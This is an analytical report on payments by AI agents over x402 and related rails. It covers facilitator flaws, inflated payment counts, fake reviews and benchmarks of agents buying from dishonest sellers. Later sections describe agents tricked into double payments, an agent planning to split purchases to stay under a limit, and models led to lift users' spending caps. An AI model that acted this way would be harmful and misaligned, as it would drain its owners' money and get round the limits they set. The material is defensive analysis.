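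| Who bears a loss? | Usually the buyer, or a seller who delivers too early | The same for stablecoins, card rules otherwise | Whoever the payment method's rules make responsible, with mandates as evidence | The shop or the bank, under card rules | The shop or the bank, though the rules for agents' mistakes are unsettled |
| Who earns more when volume rises? | Facilitators that charge per payment | Payment processors | Nobody through AP2 itself | The payment processor | Banks and card networks |

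An agent could combine these rails, using ERC-8004 to choose a seller, a mandate to prove that its owner permits the purchase, and x402 to pay. More companies would then have to write correct software, which research on x402 suggests is difficult.

### Flaws in x402's facilitators

Wang and colleagues tested the 15 largest facilitators, which together handled 99% of the x402 payments they observed. They played both buyer and seller, using their own money and test networks where possible, and sent each facilitator altered payments that it should have rejected. They checked eight rules, such as refusing expired authorizations and checking a payment again just before submitting it. Every facilitator broke at least one. Wang and colleagues counted 49 violations and derived 31 vulnerabilities from them:

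| Risk | What can happen | Who loses | Facilitators affected |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Service denial | Payments that can't succeed use up the facilitator's money and disrupt sales | Facilitators, sellers and waiting customers | 15 |
| Free shopping | A seller delivers without getting paid | Sellers | 12 |
| Gas abuse | The facilitator pays for computation unrelated to the purchase | Facilitators | 3 |
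| Asset theft | Someone takes the facilitator's own tokens | Facilitators | 1 |

A CryptoSlate headline quoted in Four Pillars' *Centralized Responsibility Is All x402 Needs* misleadingly claimed that these flaws exposed 99% of x402 payments to asset theft and free shopping. The 99% is the combined share of all 15 facilitators. Only one of them was open to asset theft, and the tokens at risk belonged to that facilitator, not to the buyers. Wang and colleagues fully demonstrated free shopping at only two facilitators. At ten others, it depended on whether a seller delivered before settlement. This was a realistic concern, since Coinbase's own code for Flask, a popular tool for building websites, had done so.

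The measured losses were small. Between October and December 2025, about 2% of x402 payments on Base failed, along with far fewer on Solana, and the failures cost facilitators about $5,800 in fees. More than half of the failures on Base involved authorizations that had already been used or cancelled. All of these, about a million, came from 57 senders, which may have been cheats or just badly written programs that kept retrying. Most free shopping leaves no trace on the ledger, so these figures miss it.

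Facilitators have little margin to absorb such losses. The study's total of $202,000 in gas fees for about 120 million payments averages 0.17 cents each. PayAI, the second-largest facilitator, charges sellers 0.1 cents per payment after the first 10,000 each month. It says this price covers gas and other costs, but the price is lower than the 2025 average for gas alone.

Some facilitators also paid the refundable deposit, about 25 cents, when a payment required a new token account on Solana. They had funded almost 38,000 of these accounts, and five owners had created more than 1,000 each. About 61% of the accounts closed after fewer than three transfers. As with farmed airdrops, extra accounts were cheap to open, here because the facilitator paid the deposit. Wang and colleagues call the pattern consistent with abuse but don't claim to have proved it.

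The market is also concentrated. Coinbase handled about half of the payments and 65% of the money that went through the 15 facilitators in the study. Fewer than 7% of sellers used more than one facilitator, so a failure at Coinbase could stop a large part of x402. Buyers wouldn't lose access to their money, though, because Coinbase doesn't hold it when acting as a facilitator.

Wang and colleagues privately reported their findings to 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026; the other had no suitable contact. By early February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. The published study reports further fixes but omits details that could help someone exploit the remaining flaws.

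### The missing spending limit

In October 2026, news reports warned of a flaw that could drain agents' wallets and another that affected payments on Solana. The security firm V12 described both in the same post on 22 October, so they are easy to confuse. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token Balances* (2026) explains that the wallet flaw wasn't specific to Solana, and that the Solana flaw put sellers at risk, not wallets.

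The wallet flaw was the lack of a default spending limit. x402's standard software for buyers accepted the first payment option a server offered, whatever the amount. If the agent signed payments automatically and its developer hadn't set a limit, a dishonest seller could take the wallet's entire balance of a supported token just by requesting it, without a leaked key or any deception of the language model.

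The Solana flaw was in the TypeScript version of the facilitator software, which could treat permission to spend tokens later as an actual payment. A seller might then deliver and receive nothing. A third critical flaw could lead an agent to sign a login message for the wrong website.

V12 reported all three on 12 August, and the x402 Foundation released fixes on 18 August, two months before the news reports. The fixed versions for buyers are TypeScript 2.23.0, Python 2.20.0 and Go 2.23.0, according to Antipov's *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* (2026). Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks.

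But the foundation didn't describe the changes as security fixes or publish an advisory. The Hacker News found that two standard services for checking software gave no warning about the old versions. Developers who haven't updated may still be running agents without a limit. The project had handled an earlier Solana flaw better, publishing an advisory in March that GitLab lists in its database.

The new default limits each payment to $1 and allows only recognized dollar stablecoins. This protects a large balance from a single bad request, but $1 is still a hundred times the price in the earlier example, and an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day could lose $1,000 in that time. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) identifies the same gap in Cloudflare's planned wallets for agents, which limit single payments but not a series of them.

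Developers can cap total spending themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* explains that x402 now puts prices and payments in the headers of web requests, where a company's network equipment can read them without opening the rest of the message. So a company could count what its agents spend and block further payments without relying on the model.

### Old faults in the new rails

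Dogetipbot's users lost their coins because one man controlled a pooled wallet. x402 avoids this risk during payment by sending money directly from buyer to seller, and MPP's sessions hold deposits in a smart contract instead of an operator's account. Neither rail controls where the money is kept beforehand. A company can still pool its customers' money and pay through x402 when their agents buy something, which would leave those customers as exposed as dogetipbot's users. Cards leave the money with a regulated bank, and AP2 doesn't deal with custody.

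AP2 and Verifiable Intent offer the best protection against *public commands taken as authority*. If Bankr had required a mandate signed by the wallet's owner, Grok's public reply would not have been enough to release the tokens. x402 would not have helped, because Bankr would have signed the payment just as it signed the transfer. A system that only identifies agents, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or ERC-8004's identity registry, would not have helped either, because Bankr had already identified the account that sent the message.

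None of these rails gives out tokens for activity, so they avoid the fault that ruined Steemit's rankings and attracted airdrop farmers. But others can still reward activity on them, and x402 makes that activity very cheap to fake. Coinbase's facilitator charges nothing for a seller's first 1,000 payments each month, so a seller could make that many wash trades without paying Coinbase a fee. A card processor would typically charge a percentage of every sale, which makes wash trading expensive.

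A fake sale can benefit a seller even without tokens. Coinbase runs a directory called the Bazaar, where agents look for services to buy. If a seller asks for a listing, Coinbase lists the service after settling a payment for it. The payment doesn't have to come from a real customer, so a seller could get listed by buying its own product for a cent.

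## What the first measurements of agent payments found, 2025 and 2026

Fake sales also raise the number of x402 payments, which companies and journalists have cited as evidence that AI agents are already trading with one another. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth a total of $44.1 million, and about 85% of those payments stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets.

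### Finding the payments and the payers

Nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The web request behind the payment happens off the blockchain, which records only a USDC transfer that one party signed and another submitted. Other services move USDC in the same way. The USDC contract on Base recorded 140.3 million transfers of this kind, worth $772.1 million, during the 280 days.

Ling and colleagues kept only the transfers that a known facilitator had submitted. To identify facilitators, they combined a list from the data company Allium with one from x402scan, a site that tracks x402. The lists agreed on 29 of 30 names. Excluding all other transfers removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the money, so a small change in the rule can greatly change the dollar total. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted a signed payment would have given a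 total of $42.3 billion.

The address that submits a payment belongs to the facilitator, so it doesn't identify the customer. Ling and colleagues instead identified payers from the signatures and found 491,587 paying addresses, 112 of which made more than half of the payments. When they grouped addresses that seemed to share an operator, three operators accounted for more than half of the payments.

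### Does the money leave?

Most of the usual clues for spotting fake customers fail because honest agents look so much like them. A wallet's lifespan doesn't help either. About 73% of all paying addresses were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of those in the linked groups, so an investigator who treated short-lived wallets as bots would have flagged mostly the wrong ones.

Ling and colleagues therefore tested whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group:

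1. They found the *hubs*, the addresses that received most of the payments.
2. They traced where each hub's payers had got their money. They stopped at exchanges and other shared services, much as Arbitrum's developers had in their search for airdrop farmers.
3. If a hub's payers had a common funder that dealt almost only with them and the hub, they put the funder, payers and hub in one cluster. They also grouped batches of addresses with matching endings, which are very unlikely to arise by chance.
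4. They followed the money out of the hub.

The fourth step matters most. A company has good reason to fund thousands of agents' wallets, but x402 doesn't require a seller to send its receipts back to whoever funded its customers, so someone has to arrange that separately.

The researchers called a payment *fictitious* if a wallet paid itself, or if the payment was within a cluster that no money ever left. They called it *internal* if payer and recipient were in the same cluster but some money did leave. All other payments were *unattributed*, meaning the researchers found no link between payer and recipient.

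| | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | 63 cents |

Three wallets made nearly all of the fictitious payments. They began paying themselves in large numbers on 13 November 2025 and continued for two weeks at about 20 payments a second. All three stopped within the same two seconds, after making 27.1 million payments in total. Four closed clusters made most of the rest. Their hubs moved about $779,000, none of it to anyone outside the clusters.

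The largest internal cluster centres on a service called lnpay. Its funder started with $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments worth $415,765 to lnpay's hub, which returned 98.3% of that money to the funder. The original $10,000 would have had to circulate about 40 times to produce that total. Ling and colleagues classified the payments as internal instead of fictitious because $6,917 did not go back to the funder.

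A shared funder is weaker evidence than a closed loop, so they also checked how much of the internal group depended on that evidence. The three largest clusters all had at least one other sign of a link. In one, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. In another, the hub repaid its funder 16 seconds after a payer received money. Even if every cluster without a second sign had been wrongly classed as internal, the fictitious and internal groups would still make up 72% of all settlements.

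### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

The results put only loose limits on how much independent customers spent. The upper limit is $20.3 million, or 46% of the total. It combines all internal and unattributed payments, assuming that the internal ones reflected spending by real customers and the unattributed ones were genuine.

Ling and colleagues set the lower limit by counting only unattributed payments to services in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory for agents. These came to $187,861, or about $670 a day. The rest of the unattributed money went to addresses the researchers couldn't identify. Some may belong to private services with real customers, and others may be second wallets that fakers use to pay themselves.

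The upper limit is about 108 times the lower limit of $187,861. Some of the lower amount could also be fake, because a seller who funds a fake customer through an exchange leaves no link to find.

Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by having seven people label 500 payers as genuine, manufactured or unclear. They trained statistical models on the clear cases, and the models classified 88% of the unattributed payers as manufactured. The result adds little, because the labels were based on signs such as payment counts and active days, which the researchers had already argued are unreliable for agents. They acknowledge this problem and don't use the result to set the limits of their range.

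Few sellers in the directory appear to have found customers. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 offers on Base, which directed payments to only 811 addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the offers and had earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, only 52% replied with a request for payment.

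One difference was that activity among payers of the directory's services rose and fell over the day, while the linked wallets paid at an almost constant rate. This daily pattern suggests that many of the directory's payers were working for people, whose activity drops when they sleep.

### The price of a fake payment

Ling and colleagues estimated that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost $355,583, based on a sample of 39 transactions from one day in June. An x402 payment in the sample used 86,288 units of gas on average, at 0.0098 gwei per unit, or about 0.000000846 ether. Their total implies an ether price of about $3,075, which makes the gas cost 0.26 cents per payment.

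The true cost was probably lower, because gas was cheaper during the busiest months. An estimate based on 612 transactions sampled from across the whole period came to $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per payment.

The facilitators paid this gas, so it cost the fakers nothing. The three wallets that paid themselves kept all their money. Even if lnpay's operator lost all of the $6,917 that did not return to the funder, each payment cost the operator only about 0.02 cents.

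Faking payments could attract attention, because x402scan ranks services by their number of completed payments and some projects cite payment totals when promoting their tokens. A script and a little working capital were enough to rank high on x402scan, whereas a high rank on Steemit required a lot of stake, owned or rented.

The timing also fits a market driven by incentives. Payments first rose sharply in October 2025, when people used x402 to mint a token called PING and 175,234 addresses made payments. In November the number of paying addresses fell by a third, but the number of payments rose to 64.3 million. In December, 46,791 addresses made an average of 920 payments each.

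On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging a fee for each payment. The biggest lasting fall in payments in the period began that day. Several large fleets of wallets also shut down in January, so Ling and colleagues can't say how much of the fall the fee caused. Even at PayAI's price of a tenth of a cent per payment, lnpay's 31.6 million payments would have cost about $31,500.

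Hoang (2026) reported in February that x402 transactions had fallen by more than 92%, which "contradicts hype." Many of the lost transactions probably never reflected demand, though observers who took the earlier count at face value saw a collapse in demand.

### Why other counts disagree

Many of the other figures come from companies with a commercial interest. Artemis, Allium, Bitquery and Dune sell blockchain data, while TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell compliance services. Visa paid for one of the Artemis studies and helped develop MPP, which competes with x402. Several of these companies published unflattering figures, but their interests matter more when outsiders can't check the method.

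Even counts for the same month can differ widely. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares three figures for one 30-day period. The website x402.org reported $24 million, Allium's data showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an Artemis analyst removed suspected wash trades. (Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies.)

In July 2026 the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) was still citing the largest figure, 75 million transactions and $24 million in "a recent 30-day period." Ling and colleagues counted only 25.3 million payments on Base from January to late June, so OpenZeppelin's figure fits the rush of late 2025 much better.

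Dune's *Agentic payments*, a guide to one of the company's data sets, classifies agent payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. Anyone who uses that label without first filtering the data could count a wallet paying itself as trade between two companies.

Artemis keeps its method for spotting "gamed" transactions secret so that fakers can't design around it. On 13 January 2026, Jun reported in *Where you at, x402?* that the gamed share had fallen from around 90% to between 20% and 30%, and took this as a sign of real economic activity. Four weeks later, Jun reported in *x402 on Polygon* that the share had averaged 64% from 9 November to 7 February. The January figure falls inside that period, so it reflects a temporary low rather than a later improvement.

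Jun also found a large set of payments that Artemis's filter had apparently failed to remove. In the last two weeks of January, Artemis counted about 2.2 million x402 payments on the Polygon network as genuine. Jun collected the payments independently and found 2.1 million, of which 30 new wallets had made 1.93 million. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, and the wallets almost stopped paying on 1 February. Because the two totals are so close, Artemis must have accepted most of the 30 wallets' payments as genuine.

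Jun reports that the receiving address belongs to AIsa, a platform that charges agents each time they fetch data from X and other sites. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page under the title "AIsa Payment Gateway," so the payments on Polygon and those in the largest cluster on Base may involve the same business.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses Artemis's data and reports $15.0 million in payments across 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. It puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but those totals give an average of nearly 14 cents. The typical payment may well be under a cent, with a few large ones raising the average. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher total from another analysis by Visa and Artemis, which found that about 4,000 wallets made roughly 90%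 of the spending.

Visa's count of 109.6 million transactions probably includes many payments that Ling and colleagues would call internal. They found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base and 49.5 million x402 payments of any kind on Solana, or 70 million in total. If Visa's count excluded internal payments, Polygon would have to account for at least the other 39.6 million.

In TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the total.

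These screens are easier to pass than the test of whether money leaves the cluster, because a hub paid by 337 wallets looks like a seller with 337 buyers even if one party funded all the wallets.

Hodge then tried to estimate how much of the remaining money came from AI agents, using two tests. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required payers to have been active for months and to have either paid more than one seller or appeared in an ERC-8004 registry. Hodge estimated the agents' share at 0.6% (about $154,000) under the stricter test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the looser one.

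That range depends on debatable assumptions. Hodge admits that an agent with a single job may pay one service the same price every time, and these tests would misclassify it as a script. A script that buys several products at different prices would pass the looser test. If it were also registered, it would pass the registry part of the stricter test, although registration is little evidence of a working agent.

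Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports the largest total, $2.6 billion. It counts every signed USDC payment on five networks in August 2026, whether or not a known x402 facilitator submitted it. One contract on the Arbitrum network accounted for 88% of the money. That contract is a *bridge*, which moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Without it, the total is $317 million, which still includes shop purchases and deposits on a trading platform.

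Bitquery attributed very small payments to agents, which it defines as any software that pays without a person's approval. Two streams accounted for 83% of these payments. One was on Polygon, where the address Jun had examined in January received 5.7 million one-cent payments. The other came from a wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. About 2.2 million small payments remained for the month, which Bitquery calls "the honest size of agent commerce." These may well include smaller clusters, since Bitquery didn't trace who had funded each payer.

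According to Bitquery's summary, agents on Base and Polygon spent about $57,000 between them. That appears to be a mistake, because the one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to $57,000. The wallet on Base paid about 0.7 cents each time, so it would have spent roughly another $55,000 in August.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Signed USDC payments on Base through known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
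| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Payments on three networks through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments after Artemis removes wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | All signed USDC payments on five networks | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The sources also disagree about Solana. Ling and colleagues found that one address received 65% of x402 payments there, while Bitquery found that no seller received more than 5.4% of a day's payments and called Solana "the one chain that behaves like a market." Solana has no exact marker for x402 payments, so Ling and colleagues identified them using a list of facilitators, while Bitquery counted any payment of a cent or less for which someone else paid the network fee. Bitquery concedes that its wider definition includes spam, which could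 make the market look more varied than it is.

### Empty registrations and five-cent reviews

Registration totals have the same weakness as payment totals. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The test was whether the file listed a service, so the number of agents with a working one may be lower, although the paper's summary calls these services "live."

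On Ethereum, 53% of the entries had no link to a file, and nearly half came from transactions that registered several agents at once. On BSC, two templates supplied 85% of the usable descriptions. Some entries may be empty because people reserve an identity before they build the agent. Platforms also register agents for their users. One account connected to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

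The reputation registry held about 155,000 reviews, and reviewers didn't have to show that they had used the agent. On each network, at least 98.7% of the reviews came with no proof of payment or record of a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers made no signed USDC payments during the study, so they can't have paid for anything through x402 in USDC in that time.

The registry also lets reviewers give almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single review can move the average to any target *t* by giving a score of

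(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Software that reads the registry could ignore scores outside the range 0 to 100, but then an attacker would just need more reviews. Raising the average to *t* with perfect scores takes

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

reviews, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent on each network needs only one.

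The typical review cost 5.5 cents in gas on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among the agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median had received $0.70, which isn't much to steal but is 259 times the cost of a typical review there.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing the first money each reviewer's wallet had received. If wallet A funded B and B funded C, the researchers put B and C in the same group. They applied this rule across all three networks and flagged reviewers who shared an original funder.

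| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This rule could flag honest people who merely use the same exchange or wallet platform. As stated, it excludes funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges usually send withdrawals from ordinary accounts.

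Some groups of wallets look coordinated for other reasons too. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 linked wallets wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that network.

The BSC group may not have been trying to promote anyone, though. It gave a score of 70 in 73% of its reviews. Where agents on BSC also had reviews from unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers lowered the average score by a median of 9 points, whereas on Ethereum they raised it by 11. An automated rating service that used several wallets could produce the pattern on BSC. Its reviews would come from one source instead of 20 customers, but they wouldn't necessarily be dishonest.

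Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a real payment or task. A payment requirement alone would achieve little, because a seller's fake reviewer can buy the product for a cent and the seller gets the cent back. They also propose that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if a review proves false. That would be harder to get around, but someone would have to decide which reviews were false.

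### The case for real demand

Payments inside a cluster could be ordinary bookkeeping. For example, a platform that sells data to agents might give each customer's agent a wallet. The customer pays the platform $20 by card, and the platform puts $20 in the wallet. The agent spends it a cent at a time, and each cent goes to the platform's hub and then back to its treasury to fund the next customer's wallet. On the blockchain the money only moves in a circle, although a real customer has paid $20 and received the data.

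Ling and colleagues accept that this is possible and say they make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. They compare internal payments to entries in a payment processor's own ledger, which nobody counts as new merchants. One of their summaries describes 85% of settlements as operators paying "among their own addresses," but their evidence for the internal group doesn't establish that. The narrower conclusion, that those payments can't be counted as trade between independent parties, is well supported. Finding out how many customers were behind them would require the platforms' own records.

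Jun was also unsure whether the 30 wallets on Polygon were a large test by a real platform or an attempt to inflate its figures. Some services look better. Copper, a company that stores cryptocurrency for institutions, names Virtuals Protocol, BlockRun and Cluster Protocol in its newsletter *Opening bell* as registered services with metered use and no payments to themselves.

Sellers with regular business also tend to stay. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a signed payment on Base in July 2026, fewer than 6% received another in August. But the figure rises steeply with activity, according to Bitquery:

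| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

The first row looks like people trying out a new tool and then dropping it. The others suggest that about a thousand sellers kept going, but persistence is weaker evidence here than it would be for ordinary shops, because a script can keep a wallet paying after a person would have lost interest. Ling and colleagues found that fictitious payers lasted longer than payers of advertised services. A hub that runs many of its own customer wallets would appear in the bottom row. Bitquery's count also includes sellers that have nothing to do with x402.

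Some early self-payments were probably tests, since sending yourself a cent is a sensible way to check that new software works. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that the share of these testers who later paid another address rose fourfold in six months. We would expect such an increase if people were starting to use the system, but the other address may belong to the same person. Testing also can't explain the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times.

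## Tests of agents' spending and ways to limit losses, 2026

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested whether agents paid fair prices and bought the right things, which payment counts can't show. It gave 12 language models small budgets in USDC to buy financial data. Each model did 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and answered 76 research questions using live data. The models paid for all purchases through x402 on Solana.

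### Shopping among dishonest sellers

In a typical payment task, a client wants a calculation, such as the combined market value of two companies, and sets a data budget of a few cents. The agent chooses sellers and buys the share prices and filings it needs. A seller may quote more than its listed price, deliver the wrong data, or demand a second payment for something the agent has already bought. The agent then submits an answer with an expense report, and software compares the report with the payments on the blockchain.

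Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 36. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once, including Gemini and Fable, which each accepted one wrong delivery.

Two simple tricks, overpriced quotes and requests for a second payment, accounted for four fifths of the successful traps. Models accepted 60 of 343 overpriced quotes and paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a second payment that it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Sonnet had passed every task that mainly tested whether it could stay within a budget, so passing such tasks is weak evidence that a model can handle a dishonest seller.

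Paying a seller twice sometimes costs the client less than buying elsewhere. In one task, a seller asked both Claude models for another $0.001 for a filing sheet. Opus bought the sheet elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, while Sonnet paid again and failed, although it spent $0.009 less. A client might prefer Sonnet's choice in that case, but an agent that always pays again gives every seller a reason to ask for a second payment.

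The simulated sellers all shared one wallet, so an agent couldn't learn from a seller's payment history on the blockchain. The researchers chose the tricks and how often they appeared, so the results can't show how many dishonest sellers an agent would meet in practice. The simulation also left out thieves who study a particular buyer, as the attacker who robbed Jaredfromsubway did with weeks of harmless trades.

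The best scores are also uncertain, because each model did each task only once. A model that made no payment errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

### How the benchmark counts waste

Chen and colleagues estimate that the models wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100. Most of that money did not go to cheats. The cost of a task, *C*, includes both the data the agent bought and the computing needed to run the model. The wasted fraction of that cost, *u*, is 1 for a failed payment task and 0 for a successful one. For a research answer, it is the share of available points that the answer missed, so an answer scoring 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. The wasted share for each half of the benchmark is

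*r* = (sum of *C* × *u*) / (sum of *C*).

The final figure assumes that a client spends $50 of each $100 on payment tasks and $50 on research. Claude Fable 5.2, which wasted the least, wasted 2.7% of its spending on payment tasks and 39.2% on research, or about $21 of each $100 (50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392). It spent an average of $2.20 on computing for each research question and less than a cent on data, so nearly all of the $21 went to computing for incomplete answers.

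Even the waste from payment errors is mostly money spent on computing. Sonnet's payment tasks cost an average of 44 cents each, and a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent makes the task's whole cost count as wasted. This is a reasonable way to measure work a client can't use, but it greatly overstates what the sellers took.

The ranking is also uncertain. Fable's range overlaps with those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, and Opus comes first if the calculation uses what each model actually spent instead of an equal split. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the tested models, did the initial grading of the research answers, but the researchers then reviewed every score. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to test the models and so has a business interest in agents that buy things.

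### Fraud by genuine sellers

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, looked at whether software could detect fraud from the record of an agent's payments and reasoning. They simulated 20 kinds of fraud. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but might overcharge, add a fee for nothing, or charge full price for a cheaper version of the product. A check of the seller's identity finds nothing wrong, because the web address and wallet are correct and the seller delivers something.

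Their detector wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest sessions (a session is a series of actions by one agent). It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud, four of which involved genuine sellers. It caught only 3% of overcharging, because honest sellers' prices also changed. About one honest purchase in seven cost at least 15% more than the original quote, and catching many more overcharges would have required refusing roughly a fifth of honest purchases. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each quote with the listed price, but that works well only where honest sellers keep to their listed prices.

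Double payments were much easier to catch. An agent that retries a failed payment may accidentally pay twice. The detector caught 410 of 411 sessions with such accidents, and every case where a seller had caused the double payment deliberately. A program that keeps receipts and checks each new request against them could therefore have stopped many of the errors in the *Agent Money Benchmark*, whichever model was buying.

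A widely used scanner for *jailbreaks*, messages that get a model to ignore its rules, recognized a standard jailbreak but missed every fraud that Srivastava and Paul gave it. In one test sentence, an agent said it planned to split a purchase into three payments to stay under a limit.

Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which makes the detector. The detector performed poorly, so they probably didn't design the test to flatter it, but a company that works on payment fraud also benefits from evidence that existing tools fall short. They based the simulated traffic on 1,068 real payments from only six agents, and one agent made 82% of those payments. With about 30 examples of each kind of fraud, the detection rates could be off by 19 percentage points either way.

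### What it costs to have a person check

The median payment in Gordon AI's records was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, 143 times as much. At $25 an hour, $1 pays for less than two and a half minutes of work, so $1 is not a high estimate. In their test, running the detector and reviewing what it flagged cost $138 to protect $18 of payments.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $0.007 a day, spending $7 in total:

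| What a person reviews | Reviews per day | Cost per day | Cost compared with spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every payment | 1,000 | $1,000 | 143 times |
| Payments flagged by a detector with 6.5% false alarms | at least 65 | at least $65 | at least 9 times |
| A random 1% of payments | 10 | $10 | 1.4 times |
| The day's total | 1 | $1 | 14% |
| The week's total | one a week | $0.14 | 2% |

Checking a sample of payments can cost more than the overcharges it might catch. If a seller overcharges by 30% on 50 of the day's 1,000 payments, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. But the overcharges cost the agent's owner only about ten cents in total, so spending $10 on the check isn't worthwhile for that owner alone. It is worthwhile if the findings protect other buyers. If the same seller is cheating 1,000 similar agents, their combined loss is about $105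 a day.

Reviewing totals is more practical. A person who sees a week's payments grouped by seller can notice that one seller's average price has risen by a third, or that an agent paid 1,200 times for 1,000 deliveries. A $1 review can pay for itself by preventing the loss of 143 whole payments, or about 476 overcharges of 30%. But spreading payments among several payees can easily keep each seller's total small, and Gordon AI's detector missed this trick in all 27 test cases. The daily total would still include those payments, but neither total would reveal a seller who delivers a cheaper product at the usual price.

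These problems are specific to very small payments. Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05 if a review costs $1. At a median payment of $0.007, the whole process still costs 1.3 times as much as the payments it protects, even if a review costs only $0.10. For an agent that buys groceries or plane tickets, paying a person $1 to check each order is affordable.

### Caps that the model can't change

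A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to recognize fraud. If an agent can spend up to $20 a day and its owner checks the account once a week, the owner can lose at most $140 between checks, even if every payment is a mistake.

That holds only if something other than the model enforces the cap. A rule in the model's instructions isn't enough, as the loss of Freysa's pot showed. A smart contract or a wallet provider's server can add up past payments and block any new one that would exceed the limit, even if the model has been misled. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in late 2026 that most of the frontier models they tested could be led to lift their users' spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). An agent that can spend money therefore shouldn't be able to change its own limit.

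An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a purchase, and an owner whose ten agents each have a $20 daily limit can lose $200 a day. A cap on the owner's total daily spending avoids both problems. An owner could also put the limit in a signed mandate, as long as the company handling the payment adds up what the agent has already spent.

A daily spending cap low enough to prevent any serious loss would sometimes stop useful work, because an agent that normally spends $7 a day may need $30 on a busy one. A cap also doesn't stop a seller from taking a little extra every day while staying under the limit. An attacker who can't steal more than $20 might still use up the allowance to stop the agent from working.

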